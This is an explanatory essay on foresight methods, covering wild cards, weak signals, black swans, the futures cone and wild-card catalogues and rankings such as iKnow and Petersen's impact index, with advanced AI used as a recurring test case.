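# Wild cards, weak signals and deliberately implausible scenarios in foresight

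## Surprise in foresight, and the methods built to deal with it

Foresight, or futures studies, is the organised effort to think about possible futures so that people can prepare for them. Governments, armed forces, companies and charities practise it. Most practitioners study what is changing, describe several possible futures instead of forecasting one, and ask how a plan made today would fare in each. *Wild Cards* (Silva, 2013), a survey of research in the field, traces the modern practice to American defence planning after the Second World War, when officials had to decide which projects to fund without knowing what political and military conditions those projects would face.

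The best-known product of foresight is the scenario, a description of a possible future that planners use to test their thinking, not as a prediction. A water company might write one scenario in which rainfall drops by a third and another in which its largest customer closes, then look for investments that do reasonably well in both. Herman Kahn developed the technique in the 1950s to study nuclear strategy at the Rand Corporation, a research body with roots in the US air force. According to Muehlhauser (2017), some call him a "father of scenario analysis". The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought scenarios into business in the early 1970s.

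People often build scenarios from what they already know, so the futures they imagine tend to differ from the present only in scale. Silva cites two earlier critics who complained that scenario planning often just projects past experience forward. Wild cards, weak signals and deliberately implausible scenarios are all attempts to prevent this.

### Surprise-free projections

The simplest way to describe the future is to extend a trend that people have measured for years. Kahn and Wiener (1967) took a more careful version of this approach in *Toward the Year 2000*. They identified thirteen long-running trends in Western society, including urbanisation, rising literacy, growing affluence and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. They grouped the events of the century into blocks of thirty-three years to see how trends had combined, then projected population, national product and similar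 quantities to the year 2000. They called the result a "surprise-free" projection, meaning one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. *Hudson Standard World #1*, a later document from Kahn's Hudson Institute, explains the term as largely business as usual.

A surprise-free projection uses the theory and evidence that shape current expectations, as well as extrapolating from past trends. Kahn and Wiener calculated that mechanically extending the population trend would give 7.2 billion people in 2000, but their surprise-free projection was 6.4 billion. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the projection was good for one made so far ahead.

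The political forecasts were less accurate. The projection left out wars, revolutions, famines and depressions in the established nations. It also left out the possibility of China growing at 10 per cent a year, a rate China later came close to for some three decades. Kahn and Wiener expected East Germany to be among the new middle-ranking powers, but it ceased to exist in 1990.

Neither author would have been astonished, because they had already tried the exercise on the past. They asked what a surprise-free projection made in 1900 would have looked like, and came up with a confident, Western-dominated world of parliaments and progress. By 1933 there had been a world war, the fall of five major dynasties, the rise of the Soviet Union and the Great Depression. They thought it unlikely that any research group in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of what followed, and they wrote that thirty-three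 years without many surprises would itself be very surprising.

The least surprising picture of the future is almost sure to be wrong, even though it is more likely than any other single picture. Suppose a hundred independent events each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. The most likely single outcome, by a wide margin, is that none of them happens, but the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. A planner who leaves out all hundred has chosen the most likely outcome and will still be wrong in most years.

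Planners still make that bet. In *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, Bengston (2023) points to major forecasts by the US Forest Service, Bengston's own employer, that omit such events, and cites research showing that people consistently underestimate how many of them occur in total. In *Toward the Year 2000*, the sociologist Daniel Bell had already described a different weakness in *Recent Social Trends*, an American study from the 1930s that had foreshadowed many problems of the 1960s. Bell thought the study's main limitation was that it followed only statistical series, because at some point a change of scale produces a different kind of situation. Foresight writers call such a break a discontinuity, meaning a departure from trend that no one would have expected by extrapolating from past data.

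### Four terms

A **wild card** is an event that people judge unlikely but that would have very large effects. The name comes from card games, in which a wild card turns up rarely and can change the outcome. A global pandemic is the familiar example. Before 2020, any health ministry could have listed one as an unlikely disaster and planned its response, and public health experts had spent years urging governments to prepare.

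Writers disagree about what counts as a wild card. Petersen's *Wild Cards* (2001) restricts the term to events that are global in scope, fast-moving and beyond the control of any single institution. By that definition, the movement of large numbers of women into paid work in the 1950s does not count. It was a surprise and it changed families and economies, but it came slowly enough for society to adjust. The Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen also requires speed but, as Bengston notes, does not require low probability. Dropping that requirement makes sense because many epidemiologists considered a pandemic inevitable and were uncertain only about when it would happen.

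A **weak signal** is an early, ambiguous observation that may point to a coming change. In *Weak signals from the future*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, Poussa and Ylikoski (2025) stress that it is something that has already happened but seems strange or even ridiculous to the observer. One of their examples is an emergency food kit from the American retailer Costco, with a shelf life of twenty-five years, which went viral and quickly sold out. Households may have been losing faith in the food supply, or many people may have enjoyed the joke. Because the observation alone isn't enough to tell which, Dufva (2019), in *What is a weak signal?*, separates the thing itself from the news item or photograph that reports it, and both of these from anyone's interpretation of it. Interpretations vary with the observer. Poussa and Ylikoski mention Japanese foresight experts who recorded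 swimming in cold water after a sauna as a weak signal, though hardly anyone in Finland would consider it one.

A **black swan**, as the writer and statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb uses the term, is a consequential event that nobody anticipated but that seems explicable afterwards. The financial crisis of 2008 comes close. Bengston observes that hardly anyone foresaw it, not even bank executives or academic economists, yet explanations were plentiful soon after. It was not a black swan for the few people who had seen it coming, so whether an event counts as one depends on the observer.

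A **deliberately implausible scenario** must contain an element that its makers find absurd or impossible. For example, a hospital's planners might have to describe an ordinary working day in a city where nobody sleeps. While doing so, they may notice how much of the hospital depends on the assumption that patients, staff and suppliers all keep roughly the same hours.

In practice, these ideas differ in what people can do with them in advance. Planners can list a wild card, assign it a credence (their personal probability that it will happen) and prepare for it, but they can't list a black swan, because an event that someone has thought to list no longer qualifies as one. Taleb's objection to lists of surprises starts from this point. Bengston treats black swans as the undetectable kind of wild card, which is reasonable for a classification but blurs this practical difference. A weak signal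 is evidence that an event may be coming, not the event itself. The unexplained pneumonia cases that doctors in Wuhan reported in December 2019, for example, were a weak signal of the pandemic. A deliberately implausible scenario is an exercise whose subject belongs at the outer edge of the futures cone, a diagram that sorts ideas about the future from the projected to the preposterous.

The vocabulary developed over about thirty years. In a 1975 article, the management scholar Igor Ansoff urged firms to respond to weak signals before a threat or opportunity became clear. In 1992 three institutes, BIPE Conseil, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies and the Institute for the Future, issued a joint report, *Wild Cards: A Multinational Perspective*. John L. Petersen's *Out of the Blue*, a book of wild cards with a method for assessing them, followed in 1997, and Taleb's *The Black Swan*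 in 2007. Academic interest came late, and when Silva searched one large publisher's database, it contained only 71 relevant articles. Most of the 71 dated from after 2000, and about two thirds were theoretical.

### Two claims about strangeness

People who require strange ideas in their exercises believe that groups drop suggestions that sound silly. What sounds silly depends on what is normal now, so the ideas that depart furthest from the present are dropped first, out of embarrassment, before anyone has analysed them. Bell recalled in *Toward the Year 2000* that when Olaf Helmer of Rand first proposed long-range forecasting, everybody hooted. Sitra's *71 tips for identifying weak signals* says that every useful idea about the future seems ridiculous in the present. If so, requiring ridiculous ideas will let through real breaks with the present that sober discussion filters out. Petersen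 likewise holds that extraordinary events call for extraordinary approaches, and recommends intuition, associative thinking and "even dreamwork" for shaking up old assumptions. The case rests on an analogy with complex systems, such as a sandpile that collapses when one more grain lands on it, rather than on trials of the techniques.

In *Toward the Year 2000*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that futuristic novels can suggest possibilities that a less literary approach would overlook, and gave H. G. Wells as an example. Wells's *The World Set Free*, published in 1914, describes a war in the 1950s fought with "atomic bombs".

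Sceptics answer that anyone can produce an unlimited number of strange ideas by denying known facts. If people produce enough of them, a few will resemble later events by luck, and people will remember those. Wells, for example, also imagined Martians landing in Surrey, which never happened.

The disagreement involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse: the chance that a real break would sound absurd beforehand, and the chance that an absurd-sounding idea describes a real break. Sitra's maxim is about the first. A planner considering an absurd idea needs to know the second, which can be tiny even when the maxim is true. Suppose that ten real breaks lie ahead and nine of them would sound absurd today, but that people can easily think up nine thousand absurd ideas that lead nowhere. Then only about one absurd idea in a thousand describes a real break. These numbers are invented, but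 in general, the easier it is to produce absurd ideas, the weaker absurdity is as evidence of a real break.

Defenders fairly reply that the exercise need not identify scenarios that will come true. The city without sleep will never exist, but imagining it may show the hospital an assumption that a real event, such as a long power cut, could break. But this claim about the exercise's effect on participants needs its own evidence. A group told to be absurd should find important assumptions that a similar group, given the same time and told simply to think hard, would miss. Otherwise the absurdity has added only novelty.

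Wells's bombs are awkward for both camps. They were a strange idea that came true, which helps the defenders, but Wells did not get them by trying to be strange. As Iklé points out, he got the idea from reading the chemist Frederick Soddy, so it had a physical cause from the start. Foresight writers might use the word "grounding" for tying a strange idea to a cause, to the present assumption it breaks and to something people could observe. That grounding may explain most of the idea's success.

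### Advanced AI as a test

Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work, is a hard case for both claims, because experts spent decades dismissing developments that have since happened. An article in the magazine Skeptic, written some time after 2004, called the quest for human-level machine intelligence "a total failure" so far, and added that even the field's keenest advocates admitted it. That was a defensible description of the time but a poor guide to the next twenty years, since computers now hold conversations, write working software and prove new theorems. Anyone who had excluded such developments from a list because they sounded like science fiction would have left out the most important ones.

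Extending current trends, without wild imagination, can lead to an idea that experts later scoff at, as it did for Kahn and Wiener in 1967. Their list of one hundred technical innovations likely by 2000 included, at number 76, the widespread use of computers for translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and, to some degree, "as a general intellectual collaborator". They expected this decades too early, and the same list includes programmed dreams and human hibernation lasting months or years.

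Petersen's list from 2001 has a similar mixture. It includes AI as a possible trigger of wild cards, along with water scarcity, machines that manipulate matter molecule by molecule, and contact with extraterrestrial life. A quarter of a century later, AI has transformed whole professions, and no contact with extraterrestrial life is known. Readers in 2001 could not have told from the list which trigger would prove right.

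For most wild cards, such as pandemics, earthquakes and financial crashes, planners can consult a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. There is no base rate for machines that outperform human experts across most intellectual work, so planners cannot use one to judge a strange claim about them. Whether the claim sounds absurd does not help either, because people have wrongly ridiculed so many strange claims before.

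## How futurists separate plausible, possible and preposterous futures

People who call an idea about the future absurd are classifying it, usually without saying why. Futurists try to make the reasons explicit with a diagram called the futures cone. It usually lies on its side, with its tip at the present and its open end in the future. Business as usual runs along the middle, and ideas that seem stranger to whoever drew the diagram lie further out.

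### How the diagram developed

Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces the classes to a 1978 article by Norman Henchey, who divided futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable. The cone diagram came later and seems to have come from American military planners. Gall, Vallet and Yannou (2022), in *How to visualise futures studies concepts*, think a group in the US Department of Defense most likely produced the first version in late 1986. Charles Taylor of the US Army War College published it in 1990 as the "cone of plausibility", with a second cone opening backwards into the past.

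Taylor put plausible scenarios inside the cone and wild cards outside it. The 1993 edition covered 1990 to 2025 and had four scenarios and four wild cards, which Taylor called aberrant, disruptive, catastrophic and anomalous. In 1994 Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold combined Henchey's classes with the cone when writing about the future of health.

Joseph Voros began using an early version of the futures cone in 2000, as a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Australia, and published a version in 2003. By 2017 the cone had seven classes of futures. The most important addition was the preposterous class. The cone had previously ended at the possible, and Voros found that this left no room for ideas that some people vehemently refused to consider.

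### The seven classes

The table gives Voros's test for each class, with examples from transport. Only the warp drive is Voros's own example.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | Past trends simply continue | Traffic grows next year at the average rate of the past ten |
| Probable | We think it likely, usually because of current trends | Most new cars run on batteries |
| Plausible | It could happen, given how we now think the world works | A capital city bans private cars |
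| Possible | It might happen, if we gain knowledge we do not yet have | Spacecraft use a warp drive |
| Preposterous | We judge it ridiculous or impossible, or say it will never happen | Commuters walk through walls |
| Potential | It lies beyond the present moment, whether or not anyone can imagine it | Nobody can give an example of the unimagined part |
| Preferable | We think it ought to happen | Nobody dies on the roads |

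Calling a future preferable is a value judgement, so the preferable class can overlap with any of the imaginable classes. Voros once included an eighth class, the predicted future that somebody claims will happen, but dropped it because it made people less open to other possibilities.

The classes are nested, so a projected future is also probable, plausible, possible and potential. Christophilopoulos (2021), in *Special Relativity Theory Expands the Futures Cone's Conceptualisation of the Futures*, compares them to Russian dolls, with the preposterous doll containing all the smaller ones. Taken literally, that would make even business as usual ridiculous. The scheme makes more sense if "preposterous" means only the outermost layer, the futures that someone can imagine but refuses to count as possible.

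These classes are all judgements that people make in the present, so an idea can move from one to another. Voros's standard example is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, which went through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it took place. The laws of physics stayed the same throughout, but people learned more and became willing to pay for the flight.

Wild cards can fall in any ring outside the probable. In 2015 a global pandemic was a plausible wild card, because doctors understood how one could start. Taylor's drawing, by contrast, put every wild card outside the plausible. Voros also allows for wild cards that nobody has imagined, which he calls "scarlet splofflings" because no one can say what they are. These are closer to black swans than to other wild cards.

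In workshops, Voros presents the classes from the inside of the cone outward and chooses a question to suit how speculative the group should be. Asking what is projected for the next twelve months gets tame answers, while asking which impossible things might happen lets people give strange ones. The cone does not generate the answers, and Gall and colleagues stress that it is a visual aid for use with other methods.

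### The boundary of the possible

Voros calls the line between the possible and the preposterous the Clarke-Dator Boundary. It is named after the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and the futurist James Dator. Clarke's second law holds that people can find the limits of the possible only by going past them into the impossible. Dator's law is much the same as Sitra's maxim about ridiculous ideas. Gall and colleagues credit the boundary to Stuart Candy, whose 2010 dissertation drew the edge of the possible as permeable.

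Clarke's law describes how to find a limit. Like Sitra's maxim, it gives no reason to think that most attempts to go past that limit will find anything.

In a separate post on The Voroscope, *On examining Preposterous! futures*, Voros argues that when people call something impossible or say it will never happen, it usually contradicts an assumption they haven't stated. He recommends finding that assumption and checking whether it still holds.

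An idea that sounds silly may still raise a question worth a manager's time, depending on which assumption it breaks. A machine that runs for ever without fuel would break the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested for well over a century, so it can be called impossible. People may also call a hospital with no night shift impossible because they assume that patients need someone in the building, but a manager can check how many patients really do.

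### An AI idea that changed class

The idea of machines solving research-level mathematics has moved through the cone recently enough that some of the steps can be dated. In the mid-2000s it was possible in Voros's sense of needing knowledge that nobody yet had, because the machines that eventually did it depended on ways of training large neural networks that researchers had not yet worked out. A reader at the time who shared *Skeptic*'s low opinion of AI would probably have called the idea preposterous.

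By July 2025 the idea was at least plausible. That month the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of its mathematics test for AI, and the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the tier, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was now too easy a test to separate the strongest models. The two scores do not come from exactly the same test, but the revision could hardly explain a difference of more than 90 points.

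People who set test problems already know the answers. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no known proof until an AI-assisted one in November 2026. The idea had gone from a score of 5 per cent to historical fact in sixteen months.

In July 2025 a mathematician could have thought it probable that machines would do research mathematics one day, and preposterous that they would help prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. These judgments are compatible because an idea's place in the cone depends on the date attached to it. People who argue about whether something is "possible" often have different dates in mind.

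Voros's advice would have helped here. The idea could seem impossible to someone who assumes that a computer only carries out steps a person has worked out beforehand, as a pocket calculator does. A sceptic who had written that assumption down would have known to watch for a machine producing a step in a proof that nobody had given it. The sceptic would still not have known when this would happen.

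### Events that experts expect and the public does not

People often disagree about which class an idea belongs in, and the cone doesn't show this. Oliver Markley, an emeritus professor of foresight at Houston, addressed one such disagreement in a 2011 article on anticipating surprises by adding credibility to the usual criteria of probability and impact. Credibility is roughly whether non-experts believe in the event. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight and describes the scheme on the blog Hinesight, calls the addition "a genius stroke". All four types in Markley's scheme have a high impact.

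| Type | Probability, as experts see it | Credibility with non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | High |
| II | High | Low |
| III | High | Disputed |
| IV | High | High |

Type I is the classic wild card, such as a large asteroid strike, which hardly anyone denies could happen. An event can move between types. In Hines's account, climate change started as Type I, became Type II when scientists came to think it likely but most of the public had not heard of it, and became Type III once the public was arguing about it.

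Hines wonders whether "wild card" is the right name for Types II to IV. If a wild card has to be an event that people judge unlikely, the name fits only from the point of view of those who don't believe the experts. A reader of the blog objected that once a planner has assessed such an event, it is just a risk to manage. That is true for the planner, but other people's surprise can still matter. For example, an insurer who accepts the climate forecasts has to deal with customers, builders and councils who don't.

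Hines lists Markley's reasons why people reject information about a wild card:

- Passive disbelief: they don't know enough to find it credible.
- Discounting: they ignore the relevant knowledge.
- Active disbelief: they call the event impossible because it contradicts beliefs they hold dear.
- Disinformation: propagandists have disguised the evidence.
- Taboo: anyone who takes the event seriously in public loses their standing.
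- Censorship: the authorities suppress the evidence.
- Disrepute: the person giving the warning has a bad reputation.

Active disbelief is close to the unstated assumption that Voros looks for. Taboo is different because a person may privately think an event is likely but keep quiet to protect their career. Asking that person to examine their assumptions won't help, but an anonymous questionnaire might. A rule that everyone must suggest something absurd could also help, since nobody would have to explain why they raised the subject. This is a better reason to require absurd suggestions than the claim that true ideas sound silly.

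It is harder to judge how much a source's bad reputation should count. A warning can be correct whoever gives it, but some doubt is reasonable when the person's last ten warnings were false.

Markley's list explains why people might reject a true warning. But people also reject false warnings, and those who promote them can just as easily blame taboo or censorship. The evidence for the typology has a similar weakness. According to a later Hinesight post, Markley looked back at wild cards and found a point at which experts were persuaded but the mainstream was not. Judging how far to trust experts at that point would also require counting the events they were persuaded would happen but that never did.

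### Ideas that nobody has had

Groups can only classify ideas that somebody has thought of. In *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, Virmajoki (2022) draws on three debates in the philosophy of science to argue that this limit is tighter than futurists assume.

In the first debate, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of radically different theories that the evidence of their day supported equally well. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, for instance, equally supported later theories that nobody had yet imagined. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing such theories too. Stathis Psillos, another philosopher, replies that modern theories are more precise and have survived harder tests, so past failures may be a poor guide to the present. Stanford answers that specialisation and the way governments fund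 large projects have made today's scientists less adventurous than their predecessors.

The second debate concerns alternative histories of science. Luca Tambolo points out that a writer who imagines such a history has to use present-day science to judge which steps are believable, so the story drifts towards the science we have. If Robert Millikan had not measured the charge of the electron, somebody else would have measured identical electrons and found the same value. Virmajoki thinks scenarios drift in the same way, because their writers throw out whatever conflicts with current knowledge and what remains resembles the present.

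Some philosophers hold that a different but equally successful science could have developed. Their opponents tell them to produce it or be quiet. Applied to the future, this standard of proof means that the only way to show something is possible is to make it happen. A determined sceptic about machine mathematics could have rejected every argument that it was possible until a machine did it.

Virmajoki draws mostly on evidence from physics and extends it to society by analogy. The conclusion is still relevant to deliberately implausible scenarios, because people who try to be absurd work with concepts they already have, often by reversing a familiar fact. This may take them into the preposterous ring, but there is no reason to expect it to take them beyond what they can conceive. Voros accepts that some futures lie beyond that limit, and compares the cone to a headlight beam that fades into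 darkness at the edge.

### Whether the cone should widen

Virmajoki criticised the shape of the cone in the Futures of Science blog post *Time and Possibility* (2023). The diagram suggests that there are plausible futures at every date, and more of them the further ahead one looks. Virmajoki thinks the opposite is closer to the truth, because a plausible scenario needs credible assumptions and these run out as one looks further ahead. In the post's example, physicists could plausibly build a proposed giant particle collider some decades from now, but the state of physics afterwards depends on results that could overturn the knowledge needed to forecast it.

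Virmajoki also doubts that the range of what can really happen must grow. If every path leads to nuclear war or environmental collapse, the cone should narrow to something like a line.

Part of this dispute comes from counting different things. The further ahead we look, the less we know, so the number of futures we can't rule out grows while the number we can support with good reasons shrinks. Voros's diagram uses a widening cone for both, though it represents only the futures we can't rule out reasonably well. The point about catastrophe is separate, because a disaster could close off real options regardless of what we know.

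### Whose judgement the cone records

Other critics ask whose present the diagram shows and whose preferences decide which futures count as preferable. In *Calling for a Plurality of Perspectives on Design Futuring*, Howell, Schulte and colleagues (2021) object that it reduces many different lives to a single dot labelled the present. One of their alternatives starts from a different present, such as a world in which communities share their wardrobes, and works back to the moment when its history diverged from ours.

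Christophilopoulos likewise asks who is standing at the tip of the cone, and proposes using the light cone from physics instead. A light cone contains every event that something happening now could affect at or below the speed of light. This removes the observer's opinions. But light travels the length of Earth's diameter in less than a twentieth of a second, so practically everything that will ever happen on Earth falls inside the cone, and planners could not use it to tell one future from another.

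Gall and colleagues propose a more practical revision. They compared fourteen published cones and found that all of them shared only two features, a straight line of time and a widening range. Their cone has a porous edge and several winding paths to each future, with wild cards placed where the paths fork. They label the preferable region with who prefers it and why. This partly answers Howell and colleagues, but the probable and plausible regions need the same kind of label because groups disagree about those too.

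The revised cone also widens faster than the old one, on the reasoning that a new cone opens from every point along every path. This strengthens Virmajoki's objection. The revision also adds black swans but lets planners give them a small probability, which turns them back into wild cards.

### Plausibility and probability

Many scenario planners think plausibility and probability are different kinds of judgement, but the cone places the probable inside the plausible, as if they differed only in degree. Probabilities have to add up to one across a complete list of rival outcomes. We can write that list for a die because we know it has six faces, but nobody can write it for events over several decades. Shell avoided probabilities in its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s for this reason. John Verdon makes the same objection to the "probable" class in a comment under Voros's post.

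Other methods require numbers. In cross-impact analysis, for example, analysts estimate how much one event would raise or lower the chance of another. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) try to loosen a division the field had accepted for decades, hoping to open up new ways to produce scenarios. They describe their findings as tentative.

A planner can partly address Shell's objection by assigning three scenarios probabilities of 50, 25 and 10 per cent and keeping 15 per cent for everything else. The 15 per cent is a guess, but it shows that the three scenarios don't cover every possibility.

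Refusing to use numbers has its own drawback, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Suppose a planner in 2024 compared two scenarios. In the first, AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2030. In the second, AI helps to prove it by 2030 after a government institute trains a model on every published proof. The second sounds more plausible because it supplies a cause, but it cannot be more probable, since the first happens whenever the second does. A group that ranks its scenarios by plausibility alone will tend to favour the most detailed stories.

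## How wild-card catalogues are compiled and ranked

A wild-card catalogue lists unlikely events and describes each one briefly, so a planner can consider a hundred surprises without taking the time to write a full scenario for each. *Content Wild-Cards*, the contents list of a catalogue by the German futurists Angela and Karlheinz Steinmüller, includes "Infinite Energy", "Your friend, the robot" and "Anyone can be a telepath", along with a blackout and a world financial crash. On the futures cone, these entries range from plausible to preposterous.

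Nobody can prepare for every wild card in a catalogue, so compilers usually rank the entries. The ranking depends on which entries they include, whom they ask to judge them and how they word the questions.

### Entry rules

In 1994, John Rockfellow limited wild cards to events with less than a 1 in 10 chance of happening. This limit is hard to apply without a time period. An event with a 10 per cent chance each year has a 65 per cent chance of happening at least once in a decade, so it just misses the limit for an annual plan and far exceeds it for a ten-year one. Compilers also have to decide whose estimate to use, since experts and the public often disagree.

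Petersen's *Wild Cards* gives four tests for a wild card but no number. The event must be fast, global, beyond any one institution's control and potentially disruptive, for better or worse. Very few events in history pass all four. Petersen thought the stock market crash of 1929 and the depression that followed were probably the last to do so, and excluded the world wars partly because the aggressor, at least, saw them coming.

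Later compilers relaxed the rules. In *Surprising Scenarios*, Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018) include wild cards that affect only a single country, an age group or a system such as air transport. They also include planned events, such as research breakthroughs, if the consequences were unplanned. A looser definition suits clients such as airlines better, because they need to know what could ruin their industry. But it also lets in far more entries, and catalogues with different rules can't be compared by their number of entries.

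### How iKnow built its collection

The most ambitious attempt to make this work systematic was iKnow, a project that the European Commission funded from 2008 to 2011. According to its proposal, summarised on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, most futurists used wild cards only to wake up an audience, because so little of the analysis was "formalised and reproducible".

Rafael Popper of the University of Manchester led the project, with partners in Britain, Finland, Germany, Israel and the Czech Republic. They gathered wild cards and weak signals from workshops, interviews, science fiction, existing EU-funded research projects and a website open to contributors. By October 2011 the website had about 1,500 members in 75 countries. The project's handbook, *ERA Toolkit* (Ravetz, Miles and Popper, 2011), lists more than 1,000 participants from Europe, over 200 from South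 America, over 100 each from Asia and North America, and only about ten from Africa and Oceania.

The collection grew to more than 1,000 items. In one wild card, Israel and a newly independent Palestinian state join the EU after short negotiations. In another, swarms of remotely controlled cyborg insects attack people or crops. Others include a worldwide ban on surveillance cameras, first contact with extraterrestrials and a severe nuclear accident. The nuclear accident is an odd choice because the list was published seven months after the Fukushima disaster, which the same handbook gives as an example of a wild card.

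Some entries reflect the compilers' own concerns. The Commission funded iKnow from its social sciences and humanities budget, and one of the weak signals in the handbook is the worry that the Commission might downgrade research in those fields. Another is the growing interest in research on wild cards and weak signals. Both observations may have been accurate, but a group of farmers or nurses probably would not have supplied them.

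The iKnow partners did not keep wild cards and weak signals strictly apart either. A weak signal is supposed to be something that has already happened, but one of theirs was an imagined future in which people consult software agents modelled on their dead relatives. The entry describes this as a success that spreads rapidly. In 2011 it would have made a reasonable wild card.

### Gradual changes listed as wild cards

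In 2006, before iKnow began, Elina Hiltunen sorted other writers' published examples of wild cards by how quickly the change arrived. Many were gradual changes that people had called surprises because they had not been paying attention. Hiltunen recommended using weak signals to notice both sudden and gradual changes in time.

iKnow's list has the same fault. One wild card in the handbook, about more efficient renewable energy, is described there as the "gradual abandonment" of nuclear power. Another, "Silent Seas", says that the world's fisheries continue to collapse. When the project surveyed experts in Finland, one of them commented that this was already happening and would probably not stop. Petersen's list from 2001 has an AI entry worded in a similar way, in which the gap between humans and machines narrows, though Petersen presents it as a trend that could trigger a wild card.

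The distinction affects what a planner should do. A fisheries ministry can follow a slow decline in the annual catch figures and act when they fall below a set level. It can't follow a sudden event this way, so any preparation has to happen beforehand.

Apparent speed also depends on how often people check. The rise in AI models' scores on FrontierMath would have looked like a series of steps to someone who checked every new model, but like a single jump to a ministry that revised its risk list every five years.

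### Petersen's impact index

Petersen's method for ranking wild cards, the Arlington Impact Index, is named after the Arlington Institute, the American research group where he worked. Experts rate each card on seven factors. Hauptman and Steinmüller describe the factors in words, and the table shows how they apply to two imagined AI events.

In the first event, attackers find a flaw that lets them corrupt the output of every leading AI model, and the companies switch the models off for a month. In the second, AI permanently takes over most expert work in the course of twenty years. The second event is too slow to pass Petersen's entry test and is included for comparison. All the scores are illustrative and use an invented scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is the greatest impact. The totals are the sums of the scores.

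| Factor | What the expert judges | Month-long shutdown | Twenty-year takeover of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | How soon it could happen | 5 | 3 |
| Reach | Whether the effects are local, regional, national or global | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability | How exposed people and systems are | 4 | 5 |
| Certainty of outcome | How hard the consequences are to foresee | 4 | 5 |
| Opposition | How strongly people would oppose the outcome | 4 | 4 |
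| Rate of change | Whether the change takes days, months, years or decades | 5 | 1 |
| Power | How close it strikes to a person's essential being | 2 | 5 |
| Total | | 29 | 28 |

The shutdown ranks higher, although it is over in a month and the other change is permanent. None of the seven factors measures how long the effects last, and two of them, timing and rate of change, give higher scores to events that are near and fast. Counting power twice would put the permanent change ahead, 33 to 31. Hauptman and Steinmüller say that users may vary the factors to suit their study, which is sensible but also lets someone move a favourite card up the list by adjusting the weights.

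Another problem is that the certainty factor can raise an event's score simply because nobody has studied it. Greater uncertainty about the outcome raises the score, on the reasonable view that people cope badly with consequences they can't foresee, and a lack of research can create that uncertainty.

The index also omits probability, so a planner who uses it to divide a budget has to estimate each card's probability separately.

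FESTOS, another EU project, ranked new technologies before it identified any wild cards. Its experts assessed each technology by when it was likely to arrive, how easily criminals or terrorists could abuse it, and how likely and severe the threat was. The team treated low likelihood combined with high severity as a hint of a possible wild card, then looked for the event. This takes longer than brainstorming, but each card starts with a technology and a way of misusing it.

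### What iKnow asked its experts

iKnow chose 60 wild cards and 60 weak signals from its 1,000 or more items for an online survey. Experts rated each wild card on scales of 1 to 5 for how much priority policymakers should give it, how important it would be for science and innovation policy, and how well prepared decision-makers were. They also rated its likely impact on eight domains: physical infrastructure, virtual infrastructure, social welfare, the economy, security, policy and governance, the environment, and the science and innovation system.

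Hauptman and Steinmüller, who both worked on the project, report that the experts judged preparedness to be generally very low, and often non-existent, even for wild cards they considered very important. Hauptman and Steinmüller conclude that policymakers need to hear more about wild cards.

The survey had 418 participants in five countries, 89 of them in Finland, according to *iKnow Delphi 2.0 / National Survey* (Myllylä, Sajeva and colleagues, 2011), a report on the Finnish part. But respondents chose which items to answer, so in Finland only two to sixteen people rated the importance of each wild card in the main ranking.

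The Finnish team selected ten wild cards about food and energy for closer study. These four give an idea of the results:

| Wild card | Importance for Finland (1 to 5) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap water filter made with nanotechnology | 3.21 | 14 |
| The collapse of world fisheries | 3.00 | 11 |
| A shortage of phosphorus for farming, caused by algae fuel | 2.64 | 14 |
| A disease that destroys the algae the world relies on for fuel | 2.50 | 2 |

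The water filter card ranks above the fisheries card by 0.21 points, but the answers varied so much that chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.4 between groups this small. Their order is therefore almost meaningless.

The algae disease is a worse case. Its average and spread imply that one respondent gave it a 4 and the other a 1. The average of 2.5 just reached the "moderate" band, and Myllylä and colleagues then named the disease one of four wild cards that most deserved policymakers' attention.

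The wild card ranked highest in Finland was one in which universities close because their research does not meet the needs of industry. It scored the maximum of 5, but only three people rated it. Across all five countries it averaged 4.27 for importance to the EU, and a card in which the Commission stops supporting research projects averaged 4.19. No other wild card in the ranking scored close to these two. Their high scores make sense because the question was about science policy. It may also matter that 45 per cent of the respondents worked in universities.

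The wording of the questions is also a problem. One asked respondents to consider how likely an event was and then say how much priority policymakers should give it. Myllylä and colleagues report the answers as likelihoods, so the water filter has a "high" likelihood in both the short and the long term. But a respondent might well have given high priority to an event with a 2 per cent chance and terrible consequences. The survey therefore can't show whether the experts thought these events were unlikely, as wild cards are supposed to be.

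The preparedness question had a similar flaw. It used the same labels as the importance question, from "none" to "critical", and it is unclear what "critical" preparedness would mean. For the fisheries card, importance in Finland averaged 3.00 and preparedness 1.89. The low preparedness score is informative as an opinion, but subtracting it from the importance score does not measure a gap, because the two scales measure different things. The survey also did not check the opinion against evidence, such as whether a ministry had a plan.

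The experts chose from a list of research strategies for improving preparedness. Cross-national research programmes and international cooperation ranked highest for the water filter, the fisheries and the phosphorus shortage. The list did not let experts recommend smaller catch quotas for the fisheries. The project later produced 44 research recommendations (iKnow, 2011).

The organisers called the survey a Delphi, a method in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing everyone else's. Myllylä and colleagues concede that the survey alone was not a Delphi. The website didn't let people see other answers or change their own, so the raters who disagreed about algae had no chance to resolve their disagreement.

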